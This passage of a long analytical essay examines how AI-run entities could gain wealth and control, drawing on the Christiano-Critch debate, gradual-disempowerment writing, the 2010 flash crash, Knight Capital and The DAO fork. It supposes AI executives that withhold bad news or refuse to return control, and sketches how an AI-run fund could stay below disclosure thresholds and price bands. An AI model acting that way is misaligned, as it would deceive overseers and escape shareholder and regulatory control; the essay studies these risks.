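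Few companies seem to have handed many decisions to AI, although good figures on how much money AI agents commit without approval are hard to find. In mid-2025 the research firm Gartner surveyed 360 managers responsible for business software. Most of their organisations were at least testing some kind of AI agent, but only 15% of the managers were considering, testing or using agents that work without human oversight. Agents have improved a lot since then, so that percentage may well have risen.

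Companies that let software spend money tend to set limits in advance instead of approving each payment. For years, advertisers have set a daily budget and let software bid for thousands of ad slots within it. Google's 2025 payment protocol for AI agents works the same way. A user who wants an agent to buy something while she is away first signs a digital mandate with conditions such as a maximum price.

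These limits weaken one assumption of the game, that a board must choose between slow meetings and no control. A steel company could let its chief executive sign ordinary contracts in seconds and still require a vote before it buys a mine or replaces the last of the staff, losing very little speed. But there is some reason to doubt that boards would keep the limits low. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its coding agent let it work without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%, though no rival was forcing them to. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still paying attention, but a programmer can see a mistake on her screen and undo it within minutes, which a director who reads a quarterly report can't do.

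### Which side the exchange favours

Christiano has the better argument on the question he asked. Competition can explain why a board would give its chief executive more freedom, but not why a chief executive that was trying to serve the shareholders would use that freedom to ruin them, or refuse to pay them when they asked. Critch's argument needs a further reason, which he didn't fully supply. He suggested that the parts of rival countries focused on production would cooperate with each other better than the countries themselves could. Christiano asked for a concrete example, such as American and Chinese makers of the same product, and asked why competition would reward them for cooperating. Critch offered only the general possibility that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less, and planned to address the confusions in a new post.

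But Christiano's answer depends on a demanding kind of alignment. The AI chief executive has to volunteer bad news, hand back control when the board asks, and care about what the shareholders want rather than what they measure. If directors can't tell such a system from one that only appears aligned, competition gives them a reason not to spend much time finding out. Critch's mechanism then works much as he describes it, with misalignment causing harm that nobody catches because of competition.

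Christiano's side has a harder time dismissing harm to outsiders. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the thread, argued that loyal AI advisers would warn governments as well as boards, and that a few powerful states could force a slowdown to save their own leaders' lives. He thought reasonably good alignment would remove most of the risk. Critch was less confident and put the chance of human extinction this century from a race between cultures at 10% or more. Shulman's argument is strong for a danger as plain as extinction, which every government has an interest in preventing, but weaker for losses that leave governments and shareholders comfortable. Roughly four in ten American adults own no shares at all, and a chief executive perfectly loyal to its shareholders would owe those people nothing beyond what the law required.

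## How fast shares of wealth can move, and what their former owners lose

If someone sells her shares to an AI-run fund at a fair price, the sale doesn't make her poorer. If the shares were worth $300,000, she now has $300,000 in cash, and the fund has $300,000 less in cash and $300,000 more in shares. Even if everyone in the country sold to such funds, the funds' share of total wealth would stay the same as long as every price was fair. If a fund borrowed to buy more, its debts would rise by as much as its assets.

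People don't become poorer merely because AI-run entities buy things quickly. Something else has to go wrong. The buyer might pay too little, lie, or pay in a currency that later collapses. The sellers might spend the money, or find that they needed the control they gave up.

Several of these happened at once when Chicago leased out its parking meters. In December 2008 the city council approved the deal two days after the mayor announced it. For about $1.15 billion, a company led by Morgan Stanley got the income from some 36,000 meters for 75 years. The next year, the city's inspector general estimated that the meters had been worth nearly $1 billion more. Chicago spent most of the money within a few years, largely to cover budget shortfalls. It also has to compensate the company when it takes metered spaces out of use, for example to add a bus lane. If the city had got a fair price and invested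 it, its residents would have been about as rich as before, but they would still have had less control over their streets.

If a mine owner sells her mine to one of Critch's DAOs for $10 million of GasCoin and the currency then falls by 90%, she loses $9 million, even though the price was fair on the day of the sale. Underpricing may be the greater danger, because Critch's DAOs would often know more than the sellers and could profit from thousands of sales that all look voluntary. A court can undo a sale if the buyer lied, but usually not because the buyer knew more.

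### From 0.1% to half

AI-run entities can also gain a larger share of wealth if their wealth grows faster than everyone else's. Suppose its continuously compounded growth rate is higher by d, where d = 0.05 means five percentage points a year. After t years, the ratio of their wealth to everyone else's has grown by a factor of e^(dt).

If they start with 0.1% of all wealth (roughly half a trillion dollars for the world's households), the ratio of their wealth to everyone else's is 1 to 999. They own half when the ratio reaches 1 to 1, which takes ln(999)/d years, or about 6.9/d.

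Whether everyone else gets poorer in the meantime also depends on how fast total wealth grows. If total wealth grows at rate g and AI-run entities hold share s of it, everyone else's wealth grows at g − sd, so it shrinks once s is larger than g/d. The last column of the table assumes that total wealth grows by 3% a year.

| Growth advantage, d | Years from 0.1% to 50% | AI-run share at which everyone else's wealth starts to shrink |
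|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 138 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 35 | 15% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 1.5% |

An advantage of 0.05 needs no special skill. It arises if both sides earn 5% a year and one reinvests all its earnings while the other spends them. Very good investors can do somewhat better. Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, beat the American stock market by roughly nine percentage points a year over six decades.

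An advantage of 0.2 is much harder to sustain on a large scale while output grows slowly. Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund reportedly did better than that for three decades, but it stayed small by paying out its profits, because its methods didn't work with much more money. A trader who beats the market takes money from other traders, who eventually run out of it or stop trading. AI-run companies could gain more by taking customers from companies run by people. If they sold the same insurance for less, for example, profits would move to them even if people bought no more insurance than before.

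With d = 2, the ratio multiplies more than sevenfold every year. Some start-ups have grown that fast, but no large group of investors has done so for years. To do it, AI-run entities would probably need theft, seizure, enormous gifts or a jump in the prices of assets they already held. At first, the drain would reduce the annual growth of everyone else's wealth by only 0.2 percentage points, which would be easy to miss in an ordinary year on the stock market. People would notice later, though, because their wealth would begin to shrink after about sixteen months and would be falling at a rate of more than 60% a year by the time AI-run entities owned half of everything.

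### Christiano and Critch on saving

In the comments on Critch's essay, Christiano used a similar calculation to argue that people lose little by caring about things other than growth. Suppose one person saves 95% of her income while everyone else saves 99%. He estimated that her share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If everyone earns the same return, she keeps about 69% of her original share. Her loss depends only on how much the economy grows in total, whether that takes a decade or a century.

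Fast growth also makes saving easier for people who own capital. An owner with $1 million who earns 5% and spends $40,000 a year saves a fifth of her income. If returns rise to 50%, she can spend the same amount and save 92%. Christiano added that taxes typically move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than this effect does, and that wars take far more still. Easier saving doesn't help someone who starts with no capital.

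Critch agreed that supporting people would cost very little in the long run, but he worried that in the early period, entities that care only about gaining power might quickly outcompete everyone else. In his example, two rival cultures both want to preserve human values, but a subculture within one of them begins to put efficient, fully automated business first, and its companies do well. The easiest way for the other culture to keep up is to copy those companies or invest in them, and each step is too small to alarm its leaders. Christiano asked why people who want power for its own sake would gain it faster than people who want human flourishing but invest just as hard in the meantime.

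Differences in saving can't make d, the AI-run entities' advantage in growth rate, larger than the rate of return. Even if these entities saved everything and everyone else saved nothing, at a return of 10% they would need about 69 years to go from 0.1% of wealth to half. To do it in five years, they would need a d of about 1.4 per year. So Critch's early period requires a large gap in returns, perhaps because companies run by people are much slower.

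But his example may be about control rather than wealth. An investor who buys shares in one of the ruthless companies still has her wealth, and may well get richer. She has also funded the growth of a company that nobody runs according to her values. Shareholders are in a similar position when their boards stop checking on an automated chief executive.

Her share of wealth would fall further if the AI systems that managed her money kept some of the returns for their own purposes. If they keep and reinvest a fraction a of everything people's capital earns, people's share will have fallen to M^(−a) of its original size once the economy has grown M-fold. Human hedge fund managers commonly take 20% of profits. At that rate, 10,000-fold growth would leave people with about 16% of their original share. If the managers took half, people would be left with 1% of it.

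### Controlling more than you own

An AI-run entity might not need half of all wealth to direct half of the economy. Suppose a company owns $800 million worth of flats and has no debts. A second company owns just over half of its shares, worth about $400 million, and nothing else. A third company owns just over half of the second, and an AI-run fund owns just over half of the third. The fund's stake is worth about $100 million, or 12.5% of the flats' value, but it can choose each company's board and so control all the flats. Each further layer halves the capital the fund needs, so with ten layers it would need about 0.1% of the flats' value.

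The other investors keep their financial claims, which together cover nearly seven eighths of the flats' value. But they now depend on a fund that bears little of the loss if it wastes their money. If the company with the flats overpays a repair firm by $8 million, and the fund owns the whole repair firm, the fund gains $8 million and bears only about $1 million of the loss. In many countries, minority shareholders who find out about such deals can sue.

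Building a stack like this takes time because other investors must put up most of the money at every layer. Buying control of the top company in an existing stack is quicker. A buyer can often control a listed company with much less than half of its shares, since small shareholders rarely vote together. If 20% is enough at each of three layers, the buyer needs only 0.8% of the capital.

American electricity companies were at the bottom of such stacks in the 1920s, some of which had many more than three layers. Congress restricted the practice in 1935, and the SEC then spent well over a decade breaking up the groups while the power stations kept producing electricity. A government that wanted to do the same to AI-run entities would need a long time and records of who owned what.

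### When prices jump

A company's shares can gain value much faster than the company can build anything, because their price depends on the profits investors expect, and those expectations can change in an afternoon. In a standard formula, a company is worth next year's profit divided by the difference between the return investors demand and the rate at which they expect profits to grow. If next year's profit is $1 billion and investors demand an 8% return, the company is worth $20 billion when they expect 3% growth and $50 billion when they expect 6%.

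Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. That would be a rise of about 64% in six months, very little of it from the new money, and a growth rate of about 1 a year in the earlier formula. A group of companies whose value kept growing that much faster than other wealth would go from 0.1% of all wealth to half in about seven years, though they could hardly keep that up for long unless the profits came too.

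People and the institutions they run own OpenAI, and its AI systems own none of it. When the company restructured in October 2025, its non-profit foundation held about 26%, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. When OpenAI's valuation rose, a homeowner in Ohio with no stake in the company still had the same house but a very slightly smaller share of the world's wealth.

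Such a gain can disappear as fast as it came, unless the owners use it to buy something else first. In January 2000 the internet company AOL agreed to merge with Time Warner, which had film studios, magazines and cable networks. Time Warner had more than five times AOL's revenue, but AOL's shares were so expensive that its shareholders got 55% of the combined company. The merger closed a year later, and by the middle of 2002 the combined company's shares were worth less than a fifth of AOL's share price when the deal was announced. AOL's former shareholders lost a great deal of money, but they had used a short-lived share price to acquire a majority stake in Time Warner's businesses. An AI-run entity with overpriced shares could buy mines or power stations in the same way, and the sellers would bear much of the loss when the price fell.

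### Can people live well on 1%?

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence without any sudden takeover. In their view, economies and governments have served people partly because they needed people's work and cooperation, and this reason weakens once machines do the work better. People might then suffer a relative loss, becoming richer while their share of the economy shrinks. The loss would be absolute if they could no longer afford what they need, for example because AI-run companies outbid them for land and energy.

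The argument also applies to the state. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has less to fear from unhappy citizens, much as some oil-rich governments do now. It might keep paying them generously, but they would have little leverage if it stopped.

In a comment on the philosophical paper *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, economics researcher Matthew Barnett wrote that people might receive less than 1% of the world's income and still have a high standard of living and be treated well. He argued that a definition of disempowerment should distinguish this outcome from much worse ones.

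His comfortable version depends on growth. If the world economy becomes a thousand times larger, 1% of it will be ten times today's total. If output stays at today's level of roughly $14,000 a person, 1% is only about $140 each per year. While physical production lags, then, people can't live well on a tiny share of income, and Barnett's distinction is no comfort to them. On the other hand, AI-run entities could hardly get 99% of an economy that wasn't growing without taking nearly everything people have, which wouldn't happen through fair purchases.

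If the growth does come, would people with 1% of the wealth be safe? In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter pointed out that aristocrats lost influence during the industrial revolution without necessarily living any worse. The commenter also compared people to retirees, who live on what they own, and noted that the law already protects individuals from a society that could easily overpower them. Another commenter asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal mechanism to keep humans out of their habitats.

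Both comparisons leave something out. Retirees can vote, and the workers who support them expect to retire too. Chimpanzees never had property rights that humans relied on in their own dealings. AI-run entities might want to keep a legal system that protected all owners, because they would need its protection from each other. But they might instead agree on rules that protected only themselves, and people with 1% of the wealth could do little about it.

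People's share of wealth is only a rough measure of how much power they have lost. People with 1% of a huge economy would still have a good deal of power if they chose their governments and those governments could enforce the law against AI-run entities. But people who owned 60% on paper and couldn't get their AI managers to sell anything would have lost most of their power.

### Who owns things once machines do the work

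Most people now live on wages, so it matters whether people can still earn them after automation. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that labour's share of income will probably approach zero, though it might settle at a low level such as 5%, or stay higher only because of a few top entertainers. The paper takes no position on whether wages would rise or fall in absolute terms.

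Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, considers the possibility that wages will fall too low to live on, even though average wages have risen through two centuries of automation. A lag in physical production makes this more likely, because copying software workers is faster than building the equipment they use. In a textbook model where capital earns a third of income, a hundredfold increase in the number of workers, with the same machines and buildings, cuts the wage by almost 80%. Better technology could offset that fall, but people without property would depend on it doing so.

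Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more hopeful about people as a whole. He argues that if AI systems don't earn wages, all income goes to the people who own capital, and AI systems could invest on their behalf. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between cheap copies might keep those wages low, or governments could tax them at more than 50%. He sees no competitive pressure to let AI systems own capital, since a person can compete by letting her AI make money without oversight. But he expects a few people to end up with most of the wealth. He guesses that this, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, is about ten times as likely as everyone losing power to AI that is technically aligned.

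Jan Kulveit replied that property rights and taxes work only if the state enforces them, so more would depend on the state. Another participant explained that someone who can still work won't starve if she loses her savings, but a pensioner who loses her pension might. Kulveit also doubted that income collected in someone's name always belongs to that person in practice. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say in what it collects or how the government spends it. A commenter objected that English kings gave up their power only after civil war, a beheading and a revolution.

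*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers the possibility that AI's share of output surges temporarily, until shortages of computers and robots hold output back. The size of the surge depends on how much existing equipment AI can operate, so old factories that need human workers would limit it. If AI can automate only some of the essential tasks, its share of income eventually falls again, and so does the inequality that comes from a few people owning most of the AI.

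In the paper's worst case, the economy grows faster but AI captures all of the extra growth. Inequality among people may then decline, because the human economy stagnates alongside a booming AI economy that hardly depends on it. A government that tracked only the gap between rich and poor people might think things were improving.

Some economists would deal with this by spreading ownership before wages disappear. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) reviews two such proposals. Julian Le Grand's "universal basic capital" would give every citizen a stake in companies. Giacomo Corneo favours a state investment fund that would collect and distribute returns on capital, avoiding some of the economic cost of very high income taxes. Under either plan, people would gain automatically when share prices jumped at companies included in their stake or the fund.

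The two plans give people different control rights. A citizen who owns shares can sell them, vote them or lose them in a bad deal. A citizen with a claim on a state fund can't sell her part to an AI-run buyer, but she depends on the government for her payments. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it roughly in half with a veto, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut in 2017. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who promised to restore the larger payments, but the legislature has mostly paid less than the old formula would have given them.

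## The 2010 flash crash and the rescue of Knight Capital in 2012

A sale at an absurd price makes one side richer at the other's expense, and trading programs can make thousands of such sales before anyone stops them. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, shares in some large American companies sold for as little as a cent, and the exchanges cancelled the worst trades that evening. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program cost the broker Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The exchanges let most of those trades stand, and five days later Knight's board gave a group of investors the right to nearly three quarters of the company in return for a rescue.

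### Twenty minutes in May 2010

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors were already selling because of the Greek debt crisis when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The group wanted to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), an edited summary of the final report by the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It finished in 20 minutes, although the same group had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, partly by hand.

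High-frequency traders, firms whose computers often hold an investment for only seconds, bought many of the first contracts and soon resold them. This raised the trading volume, so the fund group's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded nearly 2,000 contracts a second, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200 contracts.

By then hardly anyone else was buying. The E-mini lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes, until the Chicago exchange's software paused trading in it for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. A person can do little in five seconds, so the pause presumably worked by giving other programs time to send buy orders.

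Many individual shares fell furthest after that, while the E-mini was already recovering. Firms that normally stood ready to buy had programs that shut off automatically after a sharp fall, and their staff had to decide whether to switch them back on. In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, the SEC adviser Gregg Berman (2010) recounts that these firms told investigators they couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real or caused by a data fault, and that many didn't want to trade in either case. When Procter & Gamble was down 23%, buyers across the whole market didn't come up with $25 million for its shares at that price. A minute later it was down 36%, and it then rose more than 25% in five minutes.

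Orders to sell at any price were filled at "stub quotes", offers to buy for about a cent that firms had posted only because the rules required them to always quote a price. Bids for Accenture, a consulting company, fell from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The share price then recovered within seconds.

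The fall erased $862 billion of stock value in less than 20 minutes, according to Bloomberg News' *Flash Crash One Year Later and Preventive Cure Still Elusive* (2011). By about 3:00 p.m. most prices had returned to sensible levels, and the main indexes closed about 3% down. Accenture's consultants and Procter & Gamble's factories kept working as usual throughout.

Investigators took much longer to find out what had happened. SEC staff needed until mid-August to gather the share orders into one database. Berman acknowledges that the fund group's part in the crash wasn't obvious, since it sold half its contracts after 2:45, when the price was already recovering. He relies on a CFTC analysis of how the group's order changed other traders' behaviour. In 2015 American prosecutors named another cause when they charged Navinder Sarao, who had traded from his parents' house in west London, with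 placing huge orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year.

### Who cancelled 20,761 trades

The exchanges reversed the worst trades without a court or government order. The SEC reported that as the markets closed, officials from each exchange agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. For example, if a share was at $40 at 2:40, someone who sold it for $15 got it back, but someone who sold it for $17 did not and lost $23.

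The exchanges cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities, according to the CFTC and SEC. About 70% of these securities were exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares or bonds and trade like a share. Over a third of the cancelled trades were made at less than five cents. The shares in all the cancelled trades were worth $212 million at 2:40 prices. The cancellations were equivalent to less than 0.3% of the trades made in those 20 minutes, and most people who had sold at a bad price received nothing back.

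The exchanges acted under their own rules on "clearly erroneous" trades. In a statement reproduced in InvestmentNews' *No tech or system failures associated with yesterday's decline*, Nasdaq cited its rule 11890(b), which let it cancel trades on its own initiative. When an event affected five or more securities, the rules allowed exchanges to cancel trades priced at least 10% away from a reference price, or to choose a higher threshold. That afternoon they chose 60%. One exchange, BATS, later told the SEC that settling on a percentage had delayed the announcement.

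Share trades took three business days to settle at the time, so the exchanges could cancel them before the shares and money had moved. Blockchain transfers settle much sooner after they are made, and reversing one would require agreement among the network's users.

Cancelling trades also causes problems. Suppose a trader bought 1,000 shares at ten cents and sold them a minute later for $38 each. If the exchanges cancel her purchase but not her sale, she has to deliver 1,000 shares she no longer has. Several firms therefore asked the SEC to let bad trades stand at a corrected price. According to MarketWatch, firms weighed the risk of cancellation, among others, when deciding whether to keep trading during the crash. So the exchanges' power to undo trades may have made the fall slightly worse.

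### Forty-five minutes at Knight

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. In July 2012 it updated its order router, the software that sent orders to the exchanges, for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but not the eighth. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once activated that function.

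The old function was designed to stop once it had bought or sold all the shares a customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the code that kept count and didn't test the function again. When orders for the new programme reached the eighth server on the morning of 1 August, the server kept sending orders to the exchanges even after they had filled the customer's order. A customer who wanted 100 shares would get 100, and Knight would keep buying more for itself.

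In this way, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million a minute of faulty trading.

Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but staff generally didn't read emails of that kind. Senior staff saw the positions building up as soon as the market opened. The account where the shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but nothing blocked new orders when the account exceeded it. The monitoring screen showed positions without their limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

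Knight also had no instructions for staff on when to disconnect a faulty system. Staff noticed the problem almost at once but didn't know what to switch off. They tried to repair the router while it was still trading, and at one point removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began to make the same mistake. People who worry about fast-moving AI systems often ask whether anyone would notice a fault in time, and at Knight noticing early was not enough to stop it promptly.

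### Why most of Knight's trades stood

By 2012 the exchanges had much less freedom to cancel trades. In September 2010 the SEC's order *Self-Regulatory Organizations* (2010) approved new rules because the 60% threshold used after the flash crash had confused investors. When an event affected 20 or more securities, the exchanges now had to cancel trades at least 30% away from a reference price and let the rest stand. The rules began as a three-month pilot, but the exchanges later extended them, and they still applied when Knight's software failed.

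Knight had rarely moved prices that far. According to the SEC, in 37 of the 154 stocks the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of the trading. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks. Under the old rules, the exchanges could have set the threshold as low as 10%. That would have helped Knight more, but probably still not in most of the stocks.

Knight couldn't rely on the malfunction either. The exchanges had a separate provision for system failures, but the 2010 rules limited it to failures of an exchange's own systems.

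This strictness is reasonable, because many people had sold shares to Knight for slightly more than usual and had done nothing wrong. If a broker could return whatever its software bought by mistake, nobody who sold to a program could count on keeping the money. But exchanges therefore judge a trade by its price, whether or not anyone intended it. If an AI system bought $1 billion of shares at ordinary prices against its owner's wishes, the exchanges would let the purchases stand.

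### Five days to new owners

The software failure left Knight short of the capital that brokers must hold, and large customers stopped sending it orders, but the failure didn't by itself change who owned the firm. Payment for Wednesday's trades was due the following Monday, so Knight's managers had a few days to find money. Under today's one-day settlement, payment would have been due on Thursday.

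On Monday 6 August, Knight announced that six investors, including the investment firm Blackstone, the broker Jefferies and the rival trading firm Getco, would put in $400 million. In return they received preferred stock convertible into about 267 million ordinary shares at $1.50 each, roughly 73% of the enlarged company. After conversion, the shareholders who had owned all of Knight the week before would own about 27%.

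Knight's shares traded at just over $10 the day before the failure and closed at about $3 on the Monday. At that price, the new investors' shares were worth about $800 million, twice what they had paid. The existing shareholders' stake had fallen from about $1 billion to $300 million. By this rough arithmetic, the existing shareholders lost about $300 million because of the software failure and its effect on the business, and another $400 million because of the terms of the rescue. (The first figure is below Knight's $460 million loss partly because losses reduce a company's tax.) But their shares might have been worth nothing without a rescue, so Knight had little bargaining power.

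Knight's shareholders had no vote on the rescue. New York Stock Exchange rules normally require one before a company issues new shares equal to 20% or more of its existing ones. A company can skip the vote if the delay would seriously endanger its finances, and Knight used that exception.

Knight's rescuers gained the right to most of a failing company in five days, far less time than Musk needed to buy a healthy one. AI systems could probably have examined Knight's books and priced the deal even faster, but Knight's board would still have had to approve it. An AI-run fund that wanted control of companies quickly might therefore do better to keep cash ready for rescuing failing companies than to bid for healthy ones.

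Management changed more slowly than ownership. Knight's chief executive kept his job after the rescue. Getco agreed in December 2012 to merge with Knight, and the two combined on 1 July 2013, eleven months after the failure.

### Price limits since 2010

Five weeks after the flash crash, the SEC approved the first circuit breakers for individual shares, which automatically pause trading after a large price move. If a share in the S&P 500 moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes. The SEC soon extended the pauses to more shares, but they didn't apply at the start of the trading day, when Knight's software began to fail. Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* records that the SEC also approved a ban on stub quotes in November 2010.

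A system called "limit up-limit down" replaced these pauses from 2013 and became permanent in 2019. It prevents trades outside a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. The band extends 5% either way for most large companies and is wider for smaller companies and cheap shares. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. Since the bands should prevent trades at absurd prices, exchanges now have less need to cancel such trades afterwards.

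A separate set of circuit breakers stops the whole stock market. Trading halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close and again if it falls 13%, though not in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The market-wide breakers in place in 2010 did not go off during the flash crash. Today's breakers would have, because the S&P 500 was down about 8.5% at its low. They stopped trading four times in March 2020.

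Berman warned that price bands treat "only the symptom" of erratic prices, and the bands have sometimes caused problems. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 trading pauses made it hard to price funds whose underlying shares weren't trading. In June 2024, a fault in the system that publishes the bands let Berkshire Hathaway shares, worth over $600,000 each, trade at $185. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled those trades.

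### Checks before an order reaches the market

The SEC's market access rule also requires brokers to check orders before sending them. A broker must have controls designed to block orders that look like mistakes and orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset credit or capital limit. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

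This rule was already in force when Knight's software failed. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met it, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, which the SEC (2013) said were the first it had brought under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight lost in the failure, so fear of a similar loss probably did more than the penalty to make brokers careful.

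Even working controls may stop only part of a mistake. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion and dismissed a pop-up warning without reading all of it. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the order. The rest went to a program that sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order.

### Prices or ownership?

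None of these rules limits how much of a company someone can buy. An AI-run fund with $10 billion in its account could buy 4.9% of each of fifty companies worth $4 billion apiece. Each stake would be just below the 5% disclosure threshold, and the fund's broker would have no reason under the market access rule to block the orders.

If the fund bought patiently, it could stay inside the price bands too. The bands move with the price, so a share that rose steadily by 4% every five minutes would double in about an hour and a half without reaching a 5% band. A fund that bought faster would set off pauses, which might alert the company's managers that someone was buying and give them time to adopt a poison pill.

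## Votes and funds captured through code: The DAO in 2016 and Beanstalk in 2022

A fund that wants most of the votes in a listed company normally has to buy shares. On 17 April 2022, an attacker used borrowed money to gain a large majority of the votes in Beanstalk, a currency project on the Ethereum blockchain. In a single transaction, the attacker took out the loan, voted to receive the project's funds and repaid the loan, keeping about $76 million. In 2016, another attacker had drained about a third of the money in an investment fund called The DAO, and most Ethereum users agreed to reverse the transfer. Smart contracts were the only rules of ownership in both cases, so no exchange official could cancel the transfers the way officials cancelled trades after the flash crash.

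### The DAO in June 2016

The DAO was a venture capital fund without managers. Investors bought its tokens with ether, Ethereum's currency, and would vote on which projects to fund. It raised more than $150 million in May 2016, according to Fortune (2016). On 17 June, before the fund had backed any projects, an attacker exploited a flaw in the procedure for leaving it and moved about 3.6 million ether, then worth some $50 million.

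In an open letter, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that taking the ether was not theft. The writer said they had studied the code, found a feature that paid departing members extra, and "rightfully claimed" the ether. This argument is hard to dismiss if the code was the members' whole agreement, because the code did allow the withdrawal.

But the attacker couldn't spend the ether yet. A member who left The DAO could only move money into a "child DAO", a smaller copy of the fund, and had to leave it there for about 27 days. Turning it back into ordinary ether took another 34 days, according to Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016). The designers had wanted to make it difficult to take money out, and the delays trapped honest members as well as the attacker. A child DAO had the same flaw as its parent, so the attacker could have followed members into their new funds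 and drained those too.

On the day of the attack, Ethereum's creator, Vitalik Buterin, wrote in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016) that the wait gave people time to discuss what to do. He passed on a proposal to freeze the money with a software change that would reject any transaction taking ether out of The DAO or its copies. A week later, the developer Péter Szilágyi wrote in *DAO Wars* (2016) that agreeing on a question of this size was taking a surprising amount of debate. On 28 June, developers warned that the freeze would leave the network open to attack, and they dropped it. Meanwhile, volunteers who called themselves Robin Hood used the attacker's method to move much of the remaining ether out of reach. Fortune (2016) described this in September as stealing the money back.

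### How users reversed the transfer

The remaining option was a hard fork, a rule change that older software doesn't accept. Anyone who refuses to install the new software stays on the old blockchain, so a disputed hard fork can leave two blockchains with the same history up to the split.

In *To fork or not to fork*, Jeffrey Wilcke (2016) wrote for the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit behind much of the software, that no single body, including the foundation, could decide whether to fork. A vote weighted by ether would decide whether the foundation's software followed the fork by default, and it had to happen quickly. More than 85% of the votes favoured the fork, according to *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022). But Buterin (2017) noted in *Blockchain Governance Considerations* that only 4.5% of all ether was used to vote, which is roughly the amount the attacker had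 taken.

The vote didn't move any money, because miners, who then added new blocks to the record, still had to install the software. Most miners worked in large pools, and major pools with 54% of the network's computing power had voted for the change, according to *Blockchain Governance* (2020). In one pool, about two thirds of the votes were against the change. The pool joined the fork anyway, because the other major pools were joining and it didn't want to earn coins on a record everyone else had abandoned.

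The fork took place on 20 July, 33 days after the attack. It moved about 12 million ether, from both the attacker and the volunteers, into a contract that paid The DAO's investors one ether for every hundred tokens. Roughly 85% of miners followed, and investors had already collected about 4.5 million ether when Buterin announced the result in *Hard Fork Completed* (2016). The fork changed only the balances of listed accounts and left everyone else's payments in place, so it did not reverse the whole record to before the theft, as people sometimes say.

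### Arguments over the fork

Supporters could point to thousands of investors who would otherwise lose their money. They also worried about how much influence the attacker, who had about 4.5% of all ether, would gain over the network. Ethereum's developers planned to replace mining with a system in which influence depends on how much ether someone owns, and *Collective intelligence and the blockchain* (2021) explains that a holder of 5% would then become extremely influential. The waiting period gave supporters another good argument, because nobody had yet bought the drained ether. After the flash crash, by contrast, cancelling a trade could hurt someone who had already resold the shares.

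Opponents thought the fork broke the promise that made Ethereum worth using. The foundation had advertised that applications would run exactly as programmed, without interference. Ethereum Classic (2016), the group that kept the old record, objected in its declaration of independence that nobody's payments were safe if a majority could undo a payment because it disapproved of the recipient. It also called the coin vote unrepresentative. The group's founding post, Arvicco's *Let's keep the original censorship-resistant Ethereum going!* (2016), accepted forks that fixed bugs in the platform but not ones that rescued a failed contract.

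In *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote*, Peter Todd argued that if the developers released software with the fork already built in, they could hardly deny having the final say. He wanted proof that people with money at stake supported the fork. The vote that followed provided some evidence, but turnout was too low to prove much.

The fork's opponents were right that a fairly small group could take someone's coins. But the group had that power before the fork and would have kept it if the fork had failed. This is good news for anyone worried about DAOs like the ones in Critch's story, because ownership on a blockchain lasts only as long as enough people keep running software that recognises it.

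The reversal was also incomplete. Buterin explained in *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016) that everyone who had owned ether before the fork now owned the same number of coins on both records. About 15% of those involved in the decision stayed with the old record, which they renamed Ethereum Classic and which still runs. The attacker kept the drained coins on that record, where they were worth several million dollars in total, though each was worth far less than an ether.

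### A majority for one transaction

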